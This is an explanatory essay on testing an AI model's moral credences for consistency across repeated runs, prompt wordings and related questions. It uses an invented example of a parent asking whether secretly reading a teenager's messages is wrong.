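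Models that decline to take sides create another difficulty. If a model condemns secret reading in eight of 20 runs and presents both sides in the other 12, it calls the act wrong in 100% of its verdicts but only 40% of its answers. Researchers can force a choice, but a model trained to stay neutral might then pick a side for reasons unrelated to which one it finds more plausible.

The biggest difficulty is that a consistent verdict doesn't imply a high credence. A judge who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be liable will give the same judgment every time if the standard is "more likely than not". An AI that always gives the likelier verdict would say "wrong" in 20 runs out of 20 while honestly reporting 70%, and would lose 30 points under the formula. An AI that also reported 70% but said "wrong" in only 14 runs would score better, although it would tell some parents the opposite of what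 it told others.

### Twenty runs of one question

In an invented example, a researcher asks an AI the parent's question in 20 separate conversations and each time asks for the chance that secret reading is wrong.

| Stated chance that it's wrong | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 55% | 2 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 65% | 3 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 85% | 2 |

The average is 70% and the standard deviation is about 9 points. Every run gives a figure above 50%, so the verdict is always "wrong" even though the number varies. If more runs followed a bell curve with this average and spread, nearly 99% of them would also be above 50%. For the share of "wrong" verdicts to fall to 70%, the standard deviation would have to be about 38 points, which is too wide for a bell curve to fit well on a scale from 0 to 100.

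A parent sees only one run. They have a one-in-five chance of being told 70% and an even chance of being told a figure at least 10 points higher or lower. A parent who is told "85% likely wrong" can't tell from that answer that another conversation might have produced 55%.

If the AI instead translated its figures into words on the American intelligence scale, 18 of the 20 runs would give "likely" or "probably", and the two at 85% would give "very likely". The words look much more stable than the figures because one term covers most of the variation. But words are stable only when the answers don't straddle the line between two terms. On the climate panel's scale, where "likely" starts at 66%, 12 runs would give "likely" and eight would give "about as likely as not".

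The next table compares what parents would take away from a number and from "probably wrong", assuming that they accept any number they see and interpret "probably" as the Leeds students did. The last row uses the earlier example of a parent who leaves the phone alone only if the chance that reading it is wrong exceeds 60%.

| | A percentage from one run | "Probably wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the AI's average of 70% | 9 points | 21 to 23 points |
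| What the answer hides | That other runs gave 55 to 85% | The variation between runs, and where its middle lies |
| Parents who would read the messages | 25% | About 15 to 40% |

The percentage still communicates the AI's average view better, with less than half the typical error, but its advantage for this parent is no longer clear. Five of the 20 runs give a figure of 60% or lower, three of them exactly 60%, so a quarter of parents would read the messages. If the figure were always 70%, no parent who understood and trusted it would read them. Because the AI's answers vary between runs, the number loses much of the benefit of being easy to understand.

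The AI could avoid most of this by answering the question several times before it replies. Averaging 20 independent runs would typically leave an error of about 2 points. The AI could also report the spread, as in "My estimates ranged from 55 to 85%, with an average of 70%." The parent would then know how settled the answer is as well as how confident the AI is. But the spread measures how much the AI's answers vary, not the range of defensible opinions. A model that has learned to repeat "70%" in every conversation would report no spread, even if its reasons were weak.

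### Changing the wording

More runs of the same prompt can't reveal an error that affects them all. Suppose that "Is it wrong to read my 15-year-old's messages in secret?" produces an average of 70%, while "Is it wrong to check my 15-year-old's phone without telling them?" produces 50%, with the same spread around each average. If half of parents use each wording, the total variance is

variance within each wording + variance between wordings = 82.5 + 100 = 182.5

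and the standard deviation rises from 9 points to 13.5. Averaging 20 runs removes nearly all of the first part and none of the second. The parent would receive a very stable figure that depended on whether they had written "read" or "check".

Researchers have to be careful about which prompts they count as the same question. A parent who writes "I'm scared for her and want to look at her phone" has given a reason to think there might be danger, so the AI should lower its credence that looking is wrong. A parent who writes "I'm sure it's fine to look, isn't it?" has added an opinion but no facts. OpenAI told its models in 2025 not to change their stance solely to agree with the user, so lowering that credence from 70% to 50% in response to the second message would break the rule, whether or not looking is wrong.

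### Checks without an answer key

A model's numbers can also be inconsistent with one another. Researchers can check this by adapting the test that Cohen and colleagues used on people, which would show whether a model's credences in "wrong" and "acceptable" add up to 100%. If a model answers 70% to "How likely is it to be wrong?" and 45% to "How likely is it to be acceptable?", the total is 15 points too high.

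The formula for the parent's case gives a stricter test. With the earlier credences of 40% that there is no danger and 50% that privacy outweighs safety, the AI's overall figure must fall between 50% and 90%. An answer of "45% likely wrong" would be incoherent on any view of how privacy compares with safety.

The researcher can then settle the factual doubt and ask again. Told to assume that the child is in no danger, the AI should say that reading the messages is certainly wrong. Told to assume there is a danger, it should say 50%, if its view about privacy doesn't depend on the danger. Weighting these by the chance of each situation gives back the original figure:

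0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%

If the AI instead answered 95% and 65%, the weighted average would be 77%, and its original 70% would be 7 points lower than those answers imply. This test matters most when the AI names the consideration its verdict depends on. If it says the verdict depends entirely on whether the child is in danger, but its figure barely changes when the researcher tells it the answer, its explanation doesn't describe how it behaves.

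In another check, the researcher asks for a plain verdict, a word and a number in separate conversations. If a model answers "70%" when asked for a number and "almost certainly wrong" when asked for a word, two parents could get quite different impressions of the same view. At least one of the answers must misstate the model's confidence, if it has a settled confidence at all. The researcher can't tell which one from this comparison, and a model that passes every check could still be consistently wrong about snooping.

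Inconsistencies are easier to spot in numbers than in words. A 70% chance that an act is wrong and a 45% chance that it is acceptable plainly add up to more than 100%, but "probably wrong" and "quite possibly acceptable" can both sound reasonable in the same conversation. This makes percentages useful to anyone testing a model and, to some extent, to a parent. A parent who has been told how likely secret reading is to be wrong can open a new conversation, ask how likely it is to be acceptable, and check whether the two figures add up to about 100%.
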